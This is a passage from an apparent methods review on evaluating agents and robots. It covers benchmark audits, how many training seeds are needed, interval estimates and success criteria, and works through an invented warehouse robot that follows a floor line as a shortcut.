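Singh and colleagues scored their agents' choices as well as task success, but most researchers still mainly report success. The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes task completion as the predominant measure for language-model agents. It also lists measures of an agent's steps, such as how closely its actions follow an expected sequence.

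In *AgentAtlas*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) audited 15 agent benchmarks. They checked whether each one scores *control decisions* (whether to act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm or recover from a mistake), *trajectory quality* (errors along the way) and efficiency.

| | Scored directly | Partly covered | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control decisions | 2 benchmarks | 12 | 1 |
| Trajectory quality | 3 | 11 | 1 |
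| Efficiency | 0 | 6 | 9 |

None of the 15 benchmarks directly scores both control decisions and trajectory quality. These ratings are the two researchers' judgments, and they depend on which benchmarks are included. The paper's main text lists OSWorld-Human, which measures efficiency, among the 15, but its detailed table leaves it out. Under that benchmark's strict measure, a score of 42.5% fell to 17.4%.

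### Training runs and averages

Agents from the same training procedure can behave differently, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents did. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues therefore call it risky to average over only three or five runs in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). About 5% of their DQN training runs in the simple PuddleWorld environment went very badly. There is a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance that ten runs would include no such failure, so a researcher with only ten would probably conclude that the method is reliable.

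Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how much published scores depend on luck in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They repeatedly drew smaller sets of these runs and calculated the median score a paper would have reported from each set. The medians varied so much that a reliable estimate would take 50 to 100 runs, while papers typically used 3 to 10.

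They recommend reporting an interval from a *stratified bootstrap*. For each game, a program randomly draws as many runs as the researchers originally had, allowing repeats, and then averages the results over all games. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. This works well with ten runs per game, but with three the interval is too narrow.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, because a few extreme games can't dominate it. Delfosse and colleagues used it for their Atari scores. Patterson and colleagues object that it leaves out the worst quarter of the results, which may contain what a researcher most needs to know. Some of their DQN agents learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode, and an interquartile mean would have excluded those agents.

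The interquartile mean can hide bad decisions, which is a serious problem for measures of decision quality. The always-left agent's mean path efficiency over its 100 layouts was 0.94, but its interquartile mean was exactly 1 because all 10 bad results were in the lowest quarter, which that measure drops. Researchers should separate the distinguishing configurations before calculating any average of this kind.

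Patterson and colleagues suggest *tolerance intervals* for showing how much agents differ. A 90% tolerance interval is a range that should contain 90% of the agents a training procedure produces. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, it doesn't shrink towards zero as researchers add runs, because the agents still differ from one another.

### Success criteria and starting conditions

People watching the same physical robot can disagree about whether it succeeded. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe watching a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of them counted this as a failure and one as a success. They recommend writing a detailed definition of success before the test and having someone who didn't write it score the runs.

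They also tested two policies for folding a shirt, with five runs from each of five starting arrangements. The first policy succeeded in 72% of runs and the second in 80%. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements, so they differed only on the other two, where the first succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the second in 5. If the researchers had tested the first policy only from the three easy arrangements and the second only from the two hard ones, the first would have scored 100% and the second 50%.

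The first policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four of these arrangements. After the lab was reorganized, it failed in all 8 new runs from the same four. Chance alone would produce such a drop only about once in 500 times. Because the arrangements were the same, the researchers could suspect that something else in the room had changed.

In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) found that a camera's position can reverse a ranking. With the camera on the same side as the box the robot had to fill, NVIDIA's GR00T had a completion rate of 58% and π0.5 had 51%. With the camera on the opposite side, GR00T fell to 36% and π0.5 to 45%.

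Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating the policies within one session without telling the evaluator which is running. They also recommend reporting counts as well as percentages and describing the failures. In another of their tests, one policy put an energy bar on a tray in 13 of 20 runs and a second did so in 14. The first mostly failed by not gripping the bar or by dropping it. The second picked it up every time, but in its failed runs it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else.

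### Which advice researchers follow

Reinforcement learning researchers widely report confidence intervals, but often from few training runs. *CIG* (2026), for example, reports interquartile means with bootstrap intervals from five runs and calls this the accepted method. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses ten runs. On average across its tasks, the 95% interval was the mean score plus or minus 90% with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five.

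An interval can also leave out the differences between training runs. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) uses eight training seeds but calculates its intervals over episodes, as it states. Such an interval shows how precisely those agents were measured, but not how much an agent trained with a new seed might differ from them.

Robotics researchers have been slower to adopt this advice. Arkhangelskiy examined 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 on real robots. The papers typically reported 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals. If a robot succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 89%. Arkhangelskiy works for a company with a competing benchmark and chose the 13 papers, so they may not be typical. But the survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites an audit of LIBERO results in which many claimed improvements were not statistically significant.

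One exception is a team at the Toyota Research Institute, which ran 50 real and 200 simulated trials per condition, blind and in random order. According to the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the team warned that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". The institute was partly following its own advice, since Kress-Gazit and colleagues are also from there.

Others have followed parts of this approach. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) compared robot policies from identical starting states and logged a digital fingerprint of each state to prove they matched. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) trained most designs only once but retrained two close competitors five times each. The scores varied by more than a point between runs, but the same design won all five comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. Repeating only the close comparisons is a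 sensible compromise when training is expensive.

### Testing a suspected shortcut rule

The advice above mostly concerns how well an agent scores. To report the quality of its choices as well, researchers also need distinguishing configurations.

In an invented example, a company trains a warehouse robot by reinforcement learning to drive to a loading bay. Each layout has one fork, and both corridors lead to the bay, one in 20 steps and the other in 40. The robot has a map that shows the bay. It loses 1 point per step, and an episode ends after 100 steps. In training, a yellow line on the floor nearly always marked the shorter corridor.

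Before testing, the researchers write down the rule they suspect the robot is using, in this case following the line, and what they expect to see if they are right. They might suspect it from watching the robot or from searching for the layouts where it performs worst. Patterson and colleagues warn against running an experiment first and then looking for the measure on which one's own agent does best.

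*Tests should include configurations where the rule fails.* The researchers make three versions of each layout, with the line in the shorter corridor, in the longer corridor, or absent. Nothing else changes, so a consistent difference in the robot's choices must come from the line. The version without a line shows whether the robot can use the map to choose a corridor.

*Fixing the reference policy.* Here a solver can count the steps in each corridor. It uses the same map as the robot, so it has no unfair advantage. The researchers also decide in advance which differences are too small to matter. If one corridor takes 20 steps and the other 21, they might accept either.

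Evaluators can add a baseline that ignores the goal by removing the bay from the robot's map and running the same robot again, much as Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible. If its choices stay the same, they probably didn't depend on where the bay was. If the robot stops driving normally, though, the incomplete map may be the cause.

A baseline can overturn a plausible explanation. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) found that an agent with a memory outperformed one without mostly because it knew how much time had passed, rather than because it remembered the map. In small grid worlds where the agents could see only part of the map, the agent with a memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often. A memoryless agent of the same size came within 3.3 points of it when told how many steps had passed.

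The company should train several robots from different random seeds and test each of them. Otherwise it can't tell whether the training procedure tends to produce line-followers or did so once by chance.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the line leads the longer way in 2% of real layouts. A test on 500 random layouts would then include only about 10 that reveal the rule. Even if the robot chooses correctly in all 10, its true error rate p in such layouts could still be high. The chance of seeing no errors in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, as with Uesato and colleagues' rare failures. With 10 tests, that chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%. With 200 tests, it stays above 5% only until p reaches about 1.5%. Random sampling would take about 10,000 layouts to include 200 of this kind, but a generator can produce them directly.

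As with the app versions, 200 runs of one layout would not replace 200 different layouts. A similar problem arises when a robot goes from one job to the next without a reset, as in the benchmark *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026). Earlier jobs affect later ones, so researchers should count each whole run, rather than each job, as a separate test.

The same formula applies to training runs. If the company trains ten robots and none of them follows the line, up to 26% of future training runs could still produce a robot that does.

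Extra episodes can't replace extra training runs. In a simplified version of a formula that Reveron-Fonseca uses,

variance of the average = (variance between seeds) / S + (variance between episodes) / (S × E)

where S is the number of training seeds and E is the number of episodes for each. Suppose the success rates of robots from different seeds have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 2,000 episodes on one robot, the standard error is still about 10 points. With ten robots and 200 different layouts for each, the total is also 2,000 episodes, but the standard error is at most 3.4 points.

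The number of seeds required rises quickly for small differences. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two training methods, one needs about

15.7 × (σ / Δ)²

seeds per method, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives figures for a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A difference of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, and a difference of 2 points takes about 99. Using the same seeds for both methods can help, because researchers can then compare matching pairs. Reveron-Fonseca found that about ten such pairs were enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success.

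The choice of measure affects how many pairs are needed. Reveron-Fonseca also tried a yes-or-no verdict on whether each agent had "acquired" the task during training. Detecting a 10-point difference with this verdict would have taken about a hundred pairs, because 76% of the variation in the verdict came from randomness in the test episodes.

### An example of a results table

The robot and these results are invented. The results describe one trained robot in 200 layouts, each in three versions. Regret is measured in steps, and a failed episode counts as 100 steps.

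| Position of the line | Success | Choice accuracy (95% interval) | Average regret | Choice accuracy with the bay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter corridor | 198/200 (99%) | 196/200, 98% (95–99%) | 1.2 | 99% |
| Longer corridor | 194/200 (97%) | 30/200, 15% (11–21%) | 18.8 | 12% |
| No line | 192/200 (96%) | 180/200, 90% (85–93%) | 5.2 | 51% |
| Expected in use: 98% shorter, 2% longer | 99.0% | 96.3% | 1.6 | 97.3% |

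A reader who saw only the last row would think the robot was excellent. But the second row shows that it nearly always follows the line into the longer corridor. The third shows that it usually chooses correctly by the map when there is no line, so it has the necessary skill. Hiding the bay makes little difference when there is a line, so the robot seems to use the map only when it has no line to follow.

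Interpreting regret takes some care because it includes failures of skill. Suppose that in all eight failed episodes in the layouts without a line, the robot chose the right corridor but got stuck. Each failure adds 80 steps of regret, so together they account for 62% of the regret in that row. Choice accuracy in the same row is 90%, so the robot chose wrongly in only 20 of the 200 layouts.

Suppose the company trains nine more robots. When the line leads the longer way, seven of the ten choose correctly about 15% of the time and three about 90% of the time. The average is 37.5%, but none of the robots has a rate close to that. With ten robots, it is easy to list every result.

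### What the protocol costs

Testing ten robots in all three versions of 200 layouts takes 6,000 episodes, or 12,000 with the baseline. That is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a physical robot. Researchers can run fewer trials by checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is strong enough, if they use a statistical test designed for this. *Physical AI* cites one that needs up to 32% fewer trials.

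A graded measure can save even more trials. Arkhangelskiy compared robots by the full distribution of their completion times, and 25 episodes per object were usually enough to tell GR00T from an older model, ACT. Arkhangelskiy calculated that detecting a 5-point difference in success rate would take 600 to 1,500 paired trials per object. The two figures don't concern exactly the same difference, so the real saving may be smaller.

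When even this requires too many resources, Patterson and colleagues advise running a different experiment that is feasible. For the warehouse robot, that might mean testing only whether one particular robot follows the line and making no claim about the training procedure.

Reference policies are often unavailable or imperfect. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, used a reference policy to check that each test condition was solvable. The reference policy could not certify 30 conditions, but at least 29 of them were solvable, and the best tested model outperformed the reference in 28 of the 30. Leaving these conditions out had raised the models' scores and reversed the ranking of π0 and π0.5 in one part of the test. Where no good reference exists, researchers can compare related runs, as in the household tests, or measure choice accuracy only at a few forks they built themselves.

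Judges make mistakes too. Arkhangelskiy's automatic detector counted the same number of successes as the robot's operator in only 573 of 995 episodes, so a person had to review the rest. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had eight language models classify the errors in short records of agents' actions. Removing the list of possible labels lowered agreement with the expected labels by 14 to 40 percentage points. One model wrote all the records and labels, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the result mainly shows how much a judge's verdict can depend on its instructions.

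The same models identified the exact step of the decisive mistake in only 9% to 15% of cases, but came within one step in 77% to 94%. Mazaheri and Mazaheri suspect that this gap arose because the models counted steps differently. Researchers who use a judge should define what counts as a step and have people check a random sample of its verdicts, including episodes in which it reported no mistake.

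A published test set also loses value once developers can train on it, because high scores may then reflect memorization, as Zhou and colleagues concluded about LIBERO. Publishing a generator instead of fixed layouts makes answers harder to memorize, but developers can still train on its output. Such training might help the warehouse robot, since layouts with a misleading line could teach it to use the map. Good results on more of these layouts would then show that it no longer follows the line, but not whether it had learned some other shortcut.

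Reveron-Fonseca kept 64 maps sealed until the training runs and the plan for analysing them were complete. The software recorded when the maps were opened and would not open them again for a different analysis. A public benchmark could keep a sealed set for each suspected rule, but someone would have to make a new set whenever the results of the old one began to guide training.
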